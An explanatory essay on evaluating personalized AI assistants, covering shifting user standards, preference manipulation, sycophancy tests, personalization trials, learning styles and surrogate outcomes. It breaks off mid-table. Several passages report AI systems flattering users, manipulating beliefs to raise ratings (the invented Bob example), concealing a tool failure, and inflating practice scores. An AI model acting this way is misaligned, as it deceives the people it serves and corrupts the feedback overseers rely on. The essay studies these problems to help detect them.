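Health researchers have long known that people's standards can change between two ratings, a problem they call response shift. *Pooling Time Series Based on Slightly Different Questions About the Same Topic* describes a person who rated their chronic pain 7 out of 10, then rated the same pain 5 after experiencing the worse pain of a kidney stone. Someone comparing the two scores would think the chronic pain had eased.

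Something similar could happen to a person who talks every day to an assistant that is always patient. They might come to expect less accuracy from it, or more patience from their friends. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people who had used a sycophantic AI for three weeks were slightly less satisfied with their social lives. This might be because their expectations of others had changed, or because their social lives had become worse.

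There is better evidence that use changes what people want. Shi and colleagues found that people's preferences shifted towards AI after a single supportive conversation, even among those who had asked for a human. This shift need not be a distortion, because before the conversation people had on average expected less emotional support from an AI than from a human, and some may have found out that they were wrong.

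People do not always become easier to please as they use an assistant. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a month-long experiment in which people at first found an AI that sought a relationship with them 11 percentage points more engaging than one that avoided it. That appeal faded over the month. When an assistant pleases people in this way, a later rating would be more trustworthy than an early one.

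A later rating is less useful if the assistant has changed the user's beliefs. *Who's in Charge?* looked at conversations with signs that the AI's influence had taken effect. Users gave unusually few positive ratings when they had acted against their values or taken on value judgements that weren't their own, but better ratings than average when they had adopted a distorted picture of reality. Users who still hold a false belief have no reason to rate the assistant lower for it, whereas they can regret an action.

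### Whose preferences count, the earlier or the later

If an assistant can change what its user wants, "give users what they want" is no longer a complete instruction. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, set out the problem formally. Let aₜ be what the assistant does at step t, and let θₜ be the user's state of mind at that step, including their preferences and beliefs. R(aₜ; θ) is the score that a person in state θ would give to that action. An evaluator could then add up the scores in at least three ways:

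by the preferences of the moment: R(a₀; θ₀) + R(a₁; θ₁) + R(a₂; θ₂) + …

by the earliest preferences: R(a₀; θ₀) + R(a₁; θ₀) + R(a₂; θ₀) + …

by the final preferences: R(a₀; θ_H) + R(a₁; θ_H) + R(a₂; θ_H) + …

The first method, which adds up the user's ratings at each step, resembles collecting a rating after every answer. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented user, Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. If the assistant shows him one anyway, he rates it −100, but it makes him a believer, and he rates each later one +100. After three steps, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. An assistant that maximizes this total over three or more steps will make Bob a believer, although he would have objected at the start. Judging every step by his final preferences is worse still, because his original objection no longer counts.

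Judging the assistant by a user's earliest preferences would protect Bob, but it fails in other cases. If Bob had started out as a believer, the assistant would have had to keep him a believer. Derek, another invented user, badly wants to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that followed his original preference would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

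Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found a flaw in every one. Some reward influence that the user would not have wanted, and others are so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable choice. A developer must choose one objective for training, but an evaluator has an easier job because they can report whether the user approves of the assistant by their old standards and by their new ones. If the user approves by both, the result is the same whichever standards the evaluator uses.

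### Good teachers change people too

A shift in a user's preferences is not by itself evidence of harm. A good music teacher changes pupils' tastes, and friends change what people want, usually for the better. Carroll and colleagues accept that changing the user may be the main purpose of a teaching assistant or a therapy chatbot. An evaluator therefore needs some way to tell teaching from manipulation.

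One possible test is whether the user would prefer the assistant's influence to having no assistant, both as they are now and as anyone they might become. Carroll and colleagues call influence that passes this test "unambiguously desirable". Help with giving up smoking might pass, if the smoker wants to stop and the ex-smoker is glad to have stopped. But the test is too strict for much good teaching, since a teenager bored by poetry may not want to become someone who loves it.

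*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far and how fast a system may move a person's preferences, compared with how they would have developed otherwise. These limits would flag an abrupt change like Bob's. But a good course can change someone's mind in an afternoon, and an assistant could manipulate someone slowly, so size and speed are better as warning signs of manipulation than as a definition of it.

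The method of influence seems more important. A teacher can usually explain what they are doing and why without ruining the lesson, but the booking chatbot's discouragement would stop working as soon as the user learned that the tool had failed. An evaluator could therefore ask whether the influence would persist if the user knew how it worked and what the assistant had left out. This test doesn't settle every case, because people sometimes welcome flattery they recognize as such.

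Good teaching also often raises pupils' standards, which can lower their ratings of the teacher. Suppose a writing assistant increases its benefit from 6 to 7, but its user learns to notice weak sentences and now scores any given answer 1.5 points lower. If the assistant pleases the user as much as before, its rating falls by half a point. Training on ratings would then penalize the assistant for teaching that user to see its faults. This is less of a problem for a teacher whose pupils sit an independent exam.

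### Checks that an evaluator can run

An evaluator can show some of the user's conversations to people with similar knowledge and circumstances who have never used the assistant. The assistant could not have changed these people's standards or learned what pleases them individually. They also know less about the user's needs, so their score for a single answer may be wrong, and it is more informative to compare how their ratings and the user's change over time. If the user's ratings climb for six months while outsiders see no improvement in the same conversations, the evaluator should find out why. The assistant may have improved in a way only the user can see, or it may have learned to please the user.

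To detect a shift in a user's standards, the evaluator can record those standards before the person starts using the assistant. The user could write down what they want from it and score a few sample answers, then score the same samples again months later. A consistent change in the scores suggests that the user's standards have changed. Written wishes alone are probably too general to reveal such a change. Most people in the study by Kirk and colleagues stood by theirs two years later, but someone can still want "honest" answers while becoming less strict about what counts as honest.

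If nobody recorded the user's standards, medicine offers a substitute called the then-test. *Is there a response shift in generic health-related quality of life* describes its use with brain-tumour patients six months after surgery. The patients rated their present health and then rated their health before the operation again, as they now saw it. The calculation is

shift in standards = new rating of the past − original rating

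adjusted change = present rating − new rating of the past

In the invented example at the start of this section, the user originally gave the first month 6.5. By their new standards they would give it 7.5, the same as they give the assistant now. The shift is 1 point and the adjusted change is 0, so the apparent improvement disappears. But the benefit fell by a point, and the then-test doesn't detect this because the extra pleasing raised the rating by the same amount. The test also relies on people remembering the first month accurately.

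Tests with false beliefs can detect some cases where an assistant adapts its answers to please the user. The evaluator adds a false belief to a copy of the user's profile, asks a neutral question on the subject, and checks whether the answer is worse than the one given without the profile. The evaluator should also test true beliefs, since an assistant that contradicted every user would otherwise pass. *OP-Bench* (2026) also tests whether an assistant confirms memories it does not have and whether it always takes the user's side in moral disputes.

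The tests should also include questions that the assistant needs its memory to answer. When Pulipaka and colleagues passed on only the memories that closely matched the question, the average failure rate for sycophancy fell from 88% to 14%, but the rate of failing to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%.

Finally, the evaluator should run these tests on many different user profiles and look closely at the profiles with the most failures, because an assistant that misled only the 2% of users who were easiest to fool would still pass 98% of the time.

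## How to show that tailoring caused the benefit

An assistant can help everyone who uses it while its personalization adds nothing. *Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) tested whether personalization helped 400 American adults learning to write equations for fencing problems, such as a dog run with a gate. After each attempt, one group saw only the correct equation. A second group also saw an explanation that was the same for everyone. A third group got that explanation plus two or three sentences from an AI model about the mistake the person had just made. The rest talked to an AI tutor that withheld the answer and asked guiding questions.

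People given personalized explanations showed no sign of learning more than people given the standard explanation. People given the tutor scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than either group on questions like the ones they had practised, but their session took nearly twice as long.

The tutor adapted its questions to each person's replies, but it also gave people extra practice. No group had a tutor that asked everybody the same questions, so the trial can't show how much of the tutor's benefit came from adapting.

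### Four versions to compare

A fuller test would randomly assign people to no assistant, the generic version, a version tailored to them, or a version tailored to somebody else. To make the last one, the researcher gives the assistant another user's profile. Each pair of average outcomes then answers a different question:

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Generic version against no assistant | What the assistant does for people it knows nothing about |
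| Tailored to the user against no assistant | The effect of the whole product, including personalization |
| Tailored to the user against generic version | What personalization adds |
| Tailored to the user against tailored to somebody else | Whether it matters that the profile is the right one |
| Tailored to somebody else against generic version | What an ill-fitting profile does, good or bad |

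Comparing a personalized assistant with no assistant shows whether the product works, but not whether the user's profile was worth collecting. To test that, a company needs to compare the assistant with a generic version that differs only in the tailoring. In PRISM-X, for example, the individually trained model's lead nearly disappeared when it was compared with a model trained on the same people's pooled preferences.

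Comparing each user's own profile with another user's helps rule out other explanations for a benefit. Any profile may make replies longer or warmer, and a swapped profile shares those side effects. But this comparison can exaggerate the value of personalization, because a wrong profile may do harm. If people score 7 with their own profile, 5 with somebody else's and 7 with none, their own profile is better than the wrong one but no better than having no profile.

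Before recruiting anyone, researchers can also check whether the tailoring changes what the assistant does. *Learning Context Matters* (2026) points out that much work on AI tutors assumes that giving the model information about the learner will personalize the teaching, without measuring whether this changes what the tutor plans to teach. If two very different students get the same lesson plan, there is no tailoring for a trial to test.

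Political persuasion offers an unusually complete example, although changing people's minds does not necessarily benefit them. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) compared a control group with people who read a GPT-4 message tailored to their own characteristics, a message tailored to the wrong characteristics, or the best untailored message. All three messages were persuasive, but the correctly tailored one showed no advantage over the best untailored one. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* also found no evidence that tailored messages beat a generic one.

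Other results are more favourable to tailoring. According to *Tailored Truths* (2025), Tappin and colleagues found that targeting people by a few demographic facts was 70% more effective than using the best single message. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, concludes that tailoring helps in some settings but that a strong generic message often does nearly as well.

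### The gain from personalization

The persuasion studies used a demanding comparison, the best message they could give to everyone. An evaluator of assistants should do the same:

gain from personalization = average outcome under the tailored rule − average outcome under the best single version

In symbols, this is

G = E[Y(r(X))] − max over s of E[Y(s)]

Here X is what the assistant knows about a user, r(X) is the version the rule picks for that user, and Y(s) is the user's outcome with version s. E is the average over all users.

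Suppose that a tutor can teach in two styles and that its students fall into two equally large groups. The table shows how many points they gain on a test:

| Rule | Group A | Group B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style 1 for everyone | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Style 2 for everyone | 8 | 7 | 7.5 |
| The style that teaches each group more | 10 (style 1) | 7 (style 2) | 8.5 |
| The style that each group prefers | 8 (style 2) | 6 (style 1) | 7 |

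The best single style is style 1, with an average of 8. Tailoring by results raises the average to 8.5. Tailoring by preference lowers it from 8 to 7, because each group prefers the style that teaches it less. If students rate a tutor by how well it suits their tastes, tailoring by preference will get the best ratings even though it is the worst rule in the table.

A weaker comparison would overstate the benefit of tailoring by results, which is 0.5 points. The gain would appear to be 1 point compared with giving everyone style 2, and 1.5 points compared with deliberately giving students the wrong style for their group.

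The assistant also has to recognize which group a student belongs to. If it misclassifies a share e of each group, the average falls to 8.5 − 1.5e. When e is one third, tailoring does no better than giving everyone style 1, and above that it does worse.

### Learning styles

Teachers were tailoring lessons to students' preferences long before AI tutors existed. According to the theory of learning styles, different people learn best from different kinds of teaching. In its most popular version, "visual learners" should get pictures and "auditory learners" should get speech. *Learning Styles* (Pashler, McDaniel and colleagues, 2008) calls this the meshing hypothesis. It cites a count of 71 competing schemes for classifying learners, and describes a company that sold tests for about $5 per student and a basic training course for $1,225. In a later survey, cited in *The Modality-Specific Learning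 Style Hypothesis* (Aslaksen and Lorås, 2018), 93% of British schoolteachers agreed that people learn better when taught in their preferred style.

The preferences themselves are real. People give fairly consistent answers to the questionnaires from one day to another. In an experiment by Laura Massa and Richard Mayer, the answers also predicted whether college students would choose verbal or pictorial help during an electronics lesson. But as Pashler and colleagues argue, a preference for pictures does not show that the person learns more from them. They set out what a study would have to do to show that:

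1. Sort learners into groups by their style.
2. Randomly assign the learners in each group to different teaching methods.
3. Give everyone the same test.
4. Find that the method that works best for one group is not the one that works best for another.

The pattern in the last step is a crossover, in which each group does best with a different method. Without one, personalization has no advantage over teaching everyone the best single method. If visual and verbal learners both do best with pictures, everyone should get pictures, even if visual learners benefit far more. The main exception is when an expensive method helps one group and makes no difference to another, because it may then be worth finding out who belongs to which.

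Pashler and colleagues found only one study of learning styles that arguably met this standard, and it did not convince them. The study began with 324 gifted high-school students, but the relevant analysis used only the 112 who were much stronger in one kind of ability than in the others. The researchers also removed outlying scores without specifying why, and did not report the average test scores for each condition.

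Several better studies found no benefit from matching instruction to learning style. Massa and Mayer classified students using nearly 20 measures and found no tendency for them to learn more from help that matched their style. Another study, of lessons given to 123 hospital doctors in training, found no support for the prediction that matching would help. Pashler and colleagues concluded that schools had no adequate reason to use learning-style tests, though they warned that many versions of the theory had not been tested.

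### What later reviews found

Aslaksen and Lorås found ten studies that broadly followed this design and combined the results of those with enough data. Matching was associated with slightly worse scores, by 0.09 standard deviations for visual learners and 0.27 for auditory learners, but neither difference was statistically significant. The estimates were imprecise. For visual learners, the 95% interval ran from −0.74 to 0.58, so the data did not rule out a useful benefit.

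John Hattie and Timothy O'Leary later examined 17 meta-analyses. Studies that tested matching had an average effect of only 0.04 standard deviations, according to Education Research Report's *Learning Styles, Preferences, or Strategies?* (2025), which reprints their abstract. Studies that correlated students' styles with their results found an average correlation of 0.24, but the researchers often confused styles with learning strategies. A student who says "I learn by testing myself" may do well because self-testing works for almost everybody. Hattie told the news site EducationHQ that research on learning styles had shifted from testing matching to reporting such correlations, which may help explain the theory's revival.

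The most favourable review is Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger's *Is it really a neuromyth?* (2024). It combined 21 studies with 1,712 participants and found that students did 0.31 standard deviations better with matched teaching than with mismatched teaching (95% interval 0.05 to 0.57). That would be a respectable effect in education.

However, to decide whether to tailor teaching, we should compare tailored teaching with the best single version for everyone, not with mismatched teaching. In one of the studies, visual learners did 1.20 standard deviations better when the teaching matched their style, while auditory learners did 0.74 standard deviations worse when it matched theirs. Matching helped on average, but both groups learned more from the visual version, so it was best to give everyone that version. Only 11 of the 42 learning measures in the review showed a benefit from matching for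 at least two styles.

The evidence was also weak because only five of the 21 studies met the reviewers' quality standard, and all of them lasted a single session. Expectations may also explain part of the effect. Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger describe an experiment in which researchers gave students false results from a learning-styles test. The students did better with material that matched the false result, but not with material that matched their real one. An evaluator should therefore either not tell users which version of an assistant is tailored to them or describe every version in the same way.

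A recent medical trial shows how much the baseline matters. Mochida, Ishibashi and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized education approach based on cognitive psychology for endoscopic diagnosis*, taught Japanese trainee doctors to classify growths in the bowel. They tested whether each trainee's working memory was stronger for visual or verbal material, then randomly assigned the trainee to ten minutes of lessons that either matched or mismatched that strength. Forty of the 60 trainees finished. Those given matching lessons classified 61.6% of the growths correctly, compared with 53.9% for those given mismatched lessons.

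| Trainee's stronger memory | Lesson with pictures | Lesson with text |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | 62.9% | 52.3% |
| Verbal | 57.3% | 57.6% |

Trainees with stronger visual memory did much better with pictures, while the others did about equally well with either lesson. By these figures, tailoring the lesson to each of the 40 trainees would give an average of about 61.4%, and so would giving all of them pictures. Tailored lessons have an advantage of nearly 8 points over mismatched lessons, but only about 0.1 points over pictures for everyone. Only 11 trainees were in the verbal group, so the true gain over pictures for everyone could be larger, or negative.

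Pashler and colleagues accept that the best teaching depends on what a student already knows. They also describe an experiment in which questions embedded in a textbook chapter helped readers who struggled to connect ideas. Other readers gained nothing from the questions and did worse on material they did not cover. Tailoring to what students can do, as in the trial of an AI tutor that adjusted the difficulty of its problems, has better support than tailoring to what they like.

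### Why small studies miss these effects

A main effect is the average difference between two versions, and an interaction is how much that difference varies between groups of people. In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), Andrew Gelman explains why interactions are much harder to detect than main effects.

Suppose that N people fall equally into two groups, and that half of each group gets each version. Let σ be the standard deviation of their scores. The main effect is the difference between two averages, each based on N/2 people. The interaction combines four averages, each based on only N/4 people. Their standard errors, which measure the uncertainty from chance, are

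main effect: √(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

interaction: √(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

The interaction therefore has twice the standard error of the main effect. If it is also half as large, its ratio to its standard error is a quarter of the main effect's. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so matching the main effect's ratio takes 4², or 16, times as many people.

A trial needs about 500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a main effect of 0.25 standard deviations, but about 8,000 to have the same chance of detecting an interaction of 0.125. With only 500 people, the chance of detecting that interaction is about 10%, and statistically significant results would overstate it more than threefold on average. Researchers who search a small trial for a subgroup that benefited are therefore likely either to miss a real difference or to overestimate it.

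The factor of 16 depends on the size of the interaction. If a version adds 15 points for one group and 25 for the other, the interaction is half the main effect and the factor applies. If it adds 10 and 30, the factor is 4, and if it adds 0 and 40, the interaction is as easy to detect as the main effect. A strong crossover is even easier to detect. Small studies of learning styles could have found a strong crossover if one existed, but could easily have missed a slight one.

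A developer who already has a rule for tailoring can test it directly against the best single version, using only people whom the two would treat differently. In the invented example, both would give group A style 1, so the trial needs only group B. If scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, a trial with both groups needs about 3,100 students to detect the average gain of 0.5 points. A trial with group B alone needs about 780, because the gain in that group is a full point. Khambatta and colleagues took a similar approach when they compared their two news recommenders only where the recommendations differed.

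### Harm that an average can hide

A version that is better on average may still be worse for some users. If it raises scores by 2 points for 80% of users and lowers them by 3 for the rest, the average still rises by 1.

Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, give an example from a pilot with seven students and 280 rated replies. Their AI health coach could answer from the conversation alone or use tools, such as a web search or a program that analysed the student's health data. The overall score combined user satisfaction, whether the tools worked, and a small measure of engagement. They estimated that always using a tool would produce the highest overall score. But for users with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities, they estimated that always using a tool would do worse than never using one, and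 would lower satisfaction by 1.4 standard deviations.

The pilot illustrates the problem but is far too small to show who would be harmed. With seven people divided among four types, at least one type has no more than one member. Ozolcer and Bae also calculated the effects from records of past conversations, and no student had a coach that always used tools.

An evaluator should choose a few important subgroups in advance and report the results for each, with their uncertainty. Most trials will be too small to prove harm to a subgroup. But a developer doesn't need proof to let those users switch to the generic version while a larger study tests whether the harm is real.

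### Testing one person many times

Sometimes a researcher can learn more by testing the same person repeatedly. In a single-patient (N-of-1) trial, a patient switches between two treatments in random order, ideally without knowing which is which. A patient with chronic pain might take one drug for two weeks and another for the next two, then repeat the cycle several times. Gaps between treatments let the effects of the last one wear off. The result applies to that patient, even if the treatments affect other people differently.

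A user could test a sleep assistant in the same way, using the tailored version on some nights and the generic version on others. Suppose their sleep varies from night to night with a standard deviation of 30 minutes, and the tailored version adds 20 minutes. About 35 nights with each version would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, if one night's advice did not affect the next night's sleep.

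Micro-randomized trials apply the idea to small decisions across many users. Five times a day, an exercise assistant might pick at random between a tailored suggestion, a generic one and none, then record the user's steps over the next half hour. With 50 users over six weeks, this gives 10,500 decisions. Researchers can estimate whether tailored suggestions work better on average and in which circumstances, such as after lunch or in bad weather. They usually can't say with confidence whether tailoring helps a particular user.

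Both designs depend on effects that appear quickly and then fade. A walk after lunch shows up in the step count within minutes, and the effect of the suggestion that prompted it can end before the next one is sent. The designs work less well if suggestions gradually build a habit or if users tire of them, and they miss benefits that take a year to appear.

Trials that give each person both versions in turn are unreliable for learning because a good lesson has a lasting effect. A student who has learned fractions from one tutor can't learn them from scratch with another the next week. Waiting for the effect to wear off would mean waiting for the student to forget. Researchers can use a different topic for each tutor, as Boedeker and colleagues did with lectures and interactive sessions, but topics differ in difficulty, and a study habit picked up from one tutor may also help with the other's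 lessons.

Few courses have enough topics to show whether tailoring helped a particular student. If a student's scores vary between topics with a standard deviation of 10 points, and one teaching style raises them by 3 points over another, the evaluator would need about 175 topics with each style for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A tutor's developer can realistically show only that tailoring helps a certain kind of student.

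## How to estimate benefits that arrive late

A developer may have to choose between two versions of a tutor this week, although the students' exam is eight months away. Developers usually pick the version with the better early results and hope that better exam scores follow. Medical researchers face the same problem, because a trial that measures how long patients live can take years. They often measure an earlier outcome instead, called a surrogate outcome, such as whether a tumour has shrunk.

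### What a good surrogate has to do

*When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* (DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, 2020) sets two requirements for a surrogate. It must correlate strongly with the final outcome, and a treatment's effect on the surrogate must also fully capture the treatment's effect on the final outcome.

It is easy to check only whether a surrogate predicts the outcome across patients, and not whether a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome. Tumour shrinkage passes the first check, because cancer patients whose tumours shrink live longer than those whose tumours do not. But in 24 trials of checkpoint inhibitors, a class of drugs that act through the immune system, the correlation between a drug's effect on shrinkage and its effect on survival was only 0.57 (95% interval 0.23 to 0.89).

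The second requirement goes back to the statistician Ross Prentice and *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). In symbols, it is

P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S)

Here W is the treatment a person received, S is the surrogate and Y is the final outcome. Once we know S, also knowing W doesn't help us predict Y. Suppose two patients have had the same blood pressure for years, one with a drug and the other without. If blood pressure is a good surrogate for strokes, they should be equally likely to have a stroke. According to DeMets and colleagues, blood pressure has worked well as a surrogate in trials of drugs that lower it.

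### The heart drugs that raised deaths

The best-known failure comes from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). Premature heartbeats are common after a heart attack, and doctors knew that patients who had more of them were more likely to die. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed these beats, so it seemed reasonable to expect them to save lives. James Maloney's editorial *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1989) cites the manufacturers' estimate that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of the two drugs that year for various heart-rhythm problems.

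The trial enrolled people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six premature beats an hour. The researchers first checked that a drug could suppress each patient's premature beats, so by the early measure the treatment had already worked for everyone in the trial. They then randomly assigned these patients to the drug or a placebo.

In April 1989, the trial's safety board reviewed the interim results. Of 730 patients on the two drugs, 56 had died, compared with 22 of 725 on the placebo. The researchers stopped both drugs that month. NEJM Journal Watch reported the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) and 26 among 743 on the placebo (3.5%), after an average of 10 months. That is about one extra death for every 21 people treated. Arrhythmia, which doctors had hoped the drugs would prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs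 and 16 on the placebo.

A surrogate can improve while the outcome gets worse, for at least two reasons. The surrogate may be a symptom of the problem rather than a cause. For example, a damaged heart may produce premature beats and also be more likely to stop, and suppressing the beats would not repair the damage. The treatment may also affect the outcome by another route. Maloney notes that drugs of this kind can turn harmless premature beats into a lethal rhythm, although nobody established exactly why the patients in CAST died.

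Doctors may also have applied the trial's result too widely. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) argues that they extended the warning to patients with quite different heart conditions, whom CAST had not studied.

### How practice scores could mislead

The same thing can happen with a tutor. Suppose that a developer has records of past students who practised without AI, and that on average

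exam score = 30 + 0.5 × practice score

Past students averaged 60 in practice and 60 in the exam. A new tutor raises the average practice score to 80, so the formula predicts an average of 70 in the exam, a gain of 10 points. But this tutor raises practice scores by supplying answers, and its students learn less:

| | Past students | Students with the new tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Practice points from the student's own skill | 60 | 50 |
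| Practice points from the tutor's answers | 0 | 30 |
| Practice score | 60 | 80 |
| Predicted exam score | 60 | 70 |
| Actual exam score | 60 | 55 |

The developer sees only the practice score and the prediction until the exam. Exam scores then turn out to have fallen by 5 points. The formula was accurate for past students because their practice scores reflected only what they could do. A past student who scored 80 in practice would get about 70 in the exam, while a student with the new tutor and the same practice score gets 55. Prentice's condition fails because knowing which tutor the student had still helps to predict the exam score. Bastani and colleagues found the same pattern in real students, whose practice scores rose with unrestricted GPT-4 while their exam scores fell.

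### Combining several early measures

One remedy is to use more than one early measure. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several into a single prediction of the final outcome:

1. Run a short experiment with a treated group and a control group, and record the early measures for everyone.
2. Find older data on people whose early measures and final outcome are both known. It does not matter if nobody recorded what treatment these people had.
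3. Use the older data to fit a formula that predicts the final outcome from the early measures and from background facts such as age.
4. Apply the formula to each person in the experiment. The result is that person's surrogate index.
5. Subtract the control group's average index from the treated group's. The difference is the estimated long-term effect.

If the formula is a simple weighted sum, the last step amounts to multiplying the treatment's effect on each early measure by that measure's weight. Suppose that the tutor's developer adds a short quiz that students take alone, and that past data give a weight of 0.1 to practice and 0.4 to the quiz. The new tutor raises practice scores by 20 points and lowers quiz scores by 10, so the estimated effect on the exam is

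0.1 × 20 + 0.4 × (−10) = −2

The prediction now has the right sign but is still too optimistic, since the real loss is 5 points. Athey and colleagues give a similar example from advertising. Clicks predict purchases when advertisements are informative, but a clickbait advertisement can attract clicks from people with no interest in the product. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website to the prediction reduces the error.

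The method needs three assumptions:

- The treated and control groups were comparable at the start, which random assignment ensures.
- The early measures together satisfy Prentice's condition.
- The early measures predict the final outcome in the same way in the experiment as in the older data. Athey and colleagues call this comparability.

They prove that a developer can't test these assumptions with the data the method uses. A developer can check the last two only by waiting for the final outcome in at least some experiments.

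### A test on a job-training programme

Athey and colleagues tried the method on an experiment whose long-term result they already knew. In the late 1980s, researchers randomly assigned welfare recipients in Riverside, California, either to GAIN, a programme that helped them find work, or to a control group. Over the next nine years, the programme raised the average quarterly employment rate by 6.4 percentage points.

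Athey and colleagues set aside the later Riverside results and tried to predict them from the early ones. For their formula, they used the records of 13,725 people from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego. They compared the index with a simpler method, which assumes that the average effect so far will continue:

| Quarters of early data | Estimate if the effect so far continues | Estimate from the surrogate index |
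|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

With a year and a half of data, the index came within 0.3 points of the nine-year result. The simpler method gave nearly twice the true effect, because the programme's benefit faded.

This is a good result, but the test was fairly easy because the early measures included employment itself, and the first six quarters were part of the nine-year average that the index was used to predict. A developer would find it harder to predict exam scores from chat logs.

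The developer would also not know how long to wait. After one quarter, the estimate from the index was 1.1 points with a standard error of 0.3, which was precise but badly wrong. The standard error reflects chance but not the possibility that an assumption is false. With six quarters of data, Riverside passed a test of Prentice's condition but failed the test of comparability, because people there worked about 1 percentage point less than people elsewhere with similar early records. The estimate was close anyway. Without Prentice's condition, the same data would have been compatible with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points.

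### Why a new assistant is a hard case

Large online platforms have the most experience with this problem, since they run thousands of experiments a year and most last only days or weeks. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) reports what 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities agreed on at a workshop. Most did not think effects commonly reverse between the short and the long run. Microsoft, for instance, had looked for an experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction, and found none.

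Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, compared conclusions from 14 days of data with conclusions from 63 days in 200 experiments at Netflix. The two agreed about 95% of the time. Many of those agreements were probably easy because neither period showed a clear effect. Decisions based on 14 days of data would have missed at least a fifth of the changes that proved worth launching after 63 days.

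The exceptions are closer to what an assistant does. Sigerson and colleagues say that reversals are more common when a change affects content quality. Facebook once removed some of its quality measures, including the one against clickbait, from how it ranked posts for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When Bing deliberately made its search results less relevant, people worked harder to refine their searches, then gradually came back less often. An assistant that gave worse answers might likewise get more messages at first.

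The final outcome in these experiments was also activity on the platform or some other business result. An early measure that perfectly predicted whether a student would still be using a tutor in six months would not show whether the student could do algebra.

A new assistant is likely to break the comparability assumption because it changes how people produce the early measure. Past data on homework come from students who mostly did their own, and past data on how confident people feel about a contract come from people who read it or paid a lawyer to. Sigerson and colleagues report that an index usually works only for experiments of the same class, so one learned from changes to notifications could be very misleading about changes to ranking. Similarly, DeMets and colleagues warn that a surrogate that works for one class of drugs may fail for another. Replacing a tutor that gives hints with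 one that gives answers is arguably a change of class, even if the two look the same on the screen.

Personalization also makes late benefits harder to estimate, because the assistant may treat users differently. If it gives hints to confident students and answers to anxious ones, a practice score of 80 means something different in each group, so one formula for estimating later benefits from practice scores will not fit both.

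Past data can mislead even when the assistant makes no such change. Keen students tend to practise more and do better in exams, so a formula fitted to student records will overestimate what a tutor achieves by getting everyone to practise more. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that a hidden common cause like keenness can make early engagement rise while long-term retention falls.

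### Keeping randomized groups for longer

The direct alternative is to keep users in their randomly assigned groups for months and measure the outcome itself. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that even a platform that wants to rely on surrogates needs these long experiments, because nothing else can show whether a surrogate works. A few long experiments are enough to check an existing surrogate index, but learning an index from experiments alone takes at least as many as the index has components, and few platforms have that many.

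A developer can release a new version before a long experiment ends by choosing it on early evidence, giving it to most users, and keeping a small random group on the old one. If the new version leads to worse exam results, the developer can at least find out by comparing the two groups.

Dropout is the first difficulty. Suppose a tutor has 100 students. Half would score 50 on the exam and half would score 70, so the average would be 60. If 25 of the weaker students get frustrated with the tutor and quit, the average among those who remain is 63.3, even though nobody has learned anything extra. The researcher should therefore test everyone originally assigned to the tutor, including those who quit. This is hard because people who have stopped using a product rarely answer its surveys. A school can give all its pupils the same exam, but the developer of a general assistant may have to pay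 former users to take a test.

People also switch tools. If the assistant truly adds 5 points, but 20% of the people assigned to it stop using it and 40% of the control group find a similar one elsewhere, the difference between the groups shrinks to

5 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 2 points

The researcher needs about six times as many people to detect a 2-point difference as a 5-point one. The smaller figure is still useful because it measures the effect of offering the assistant to people who have alternatives, though it doesn't measure the effect of using it.

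Finally, developers replace their models every few months, so a year-long trial may produce results about a model that no longer exists. Sigerson and colleagues list this among the unsolved problems, since an experiment on a product that keeps changing measures the effect of all the changes together. For personalization, developers can partly solve this by switching off memory and profiles for a random group of users and giving them every new model on the same day as the other users. The difference between the two groups then measures what personalization added over the year, across all the models, but not which version of it helped.

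### Expert grades as a stand-in

A developer can also ask experts to grade an assistant's answers instead of waiting to see how its users fare. Experts can recognize a dangerous dose or an expensive loan when the user can't. But the grade is another surrogate, because the outcome also depends on what a particular user does with the answer.

*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much an answer's grade depends on whether the grader knows who asked. In one example, a user asks for help getting in shape for a big event, and the assistant suggests a moderate calorie deficit and advises against eating fewer than 1,200 calories a day. This advice is reasonable for a healthy 27-year-old runner but could be dangerous for a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

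People with professional experience in health or finance wrote profiles of invented clients with low, medium or high vulnerability, taking into account matters such as debt, illness and isolation. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered general questions without seeing the profiles. Another model, OpenAI's o3, then scored the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, either with a profile or without one. The table shows the range of average scores across the three assistants:

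| What the judge knew about the user | Health advice | Financial advice |
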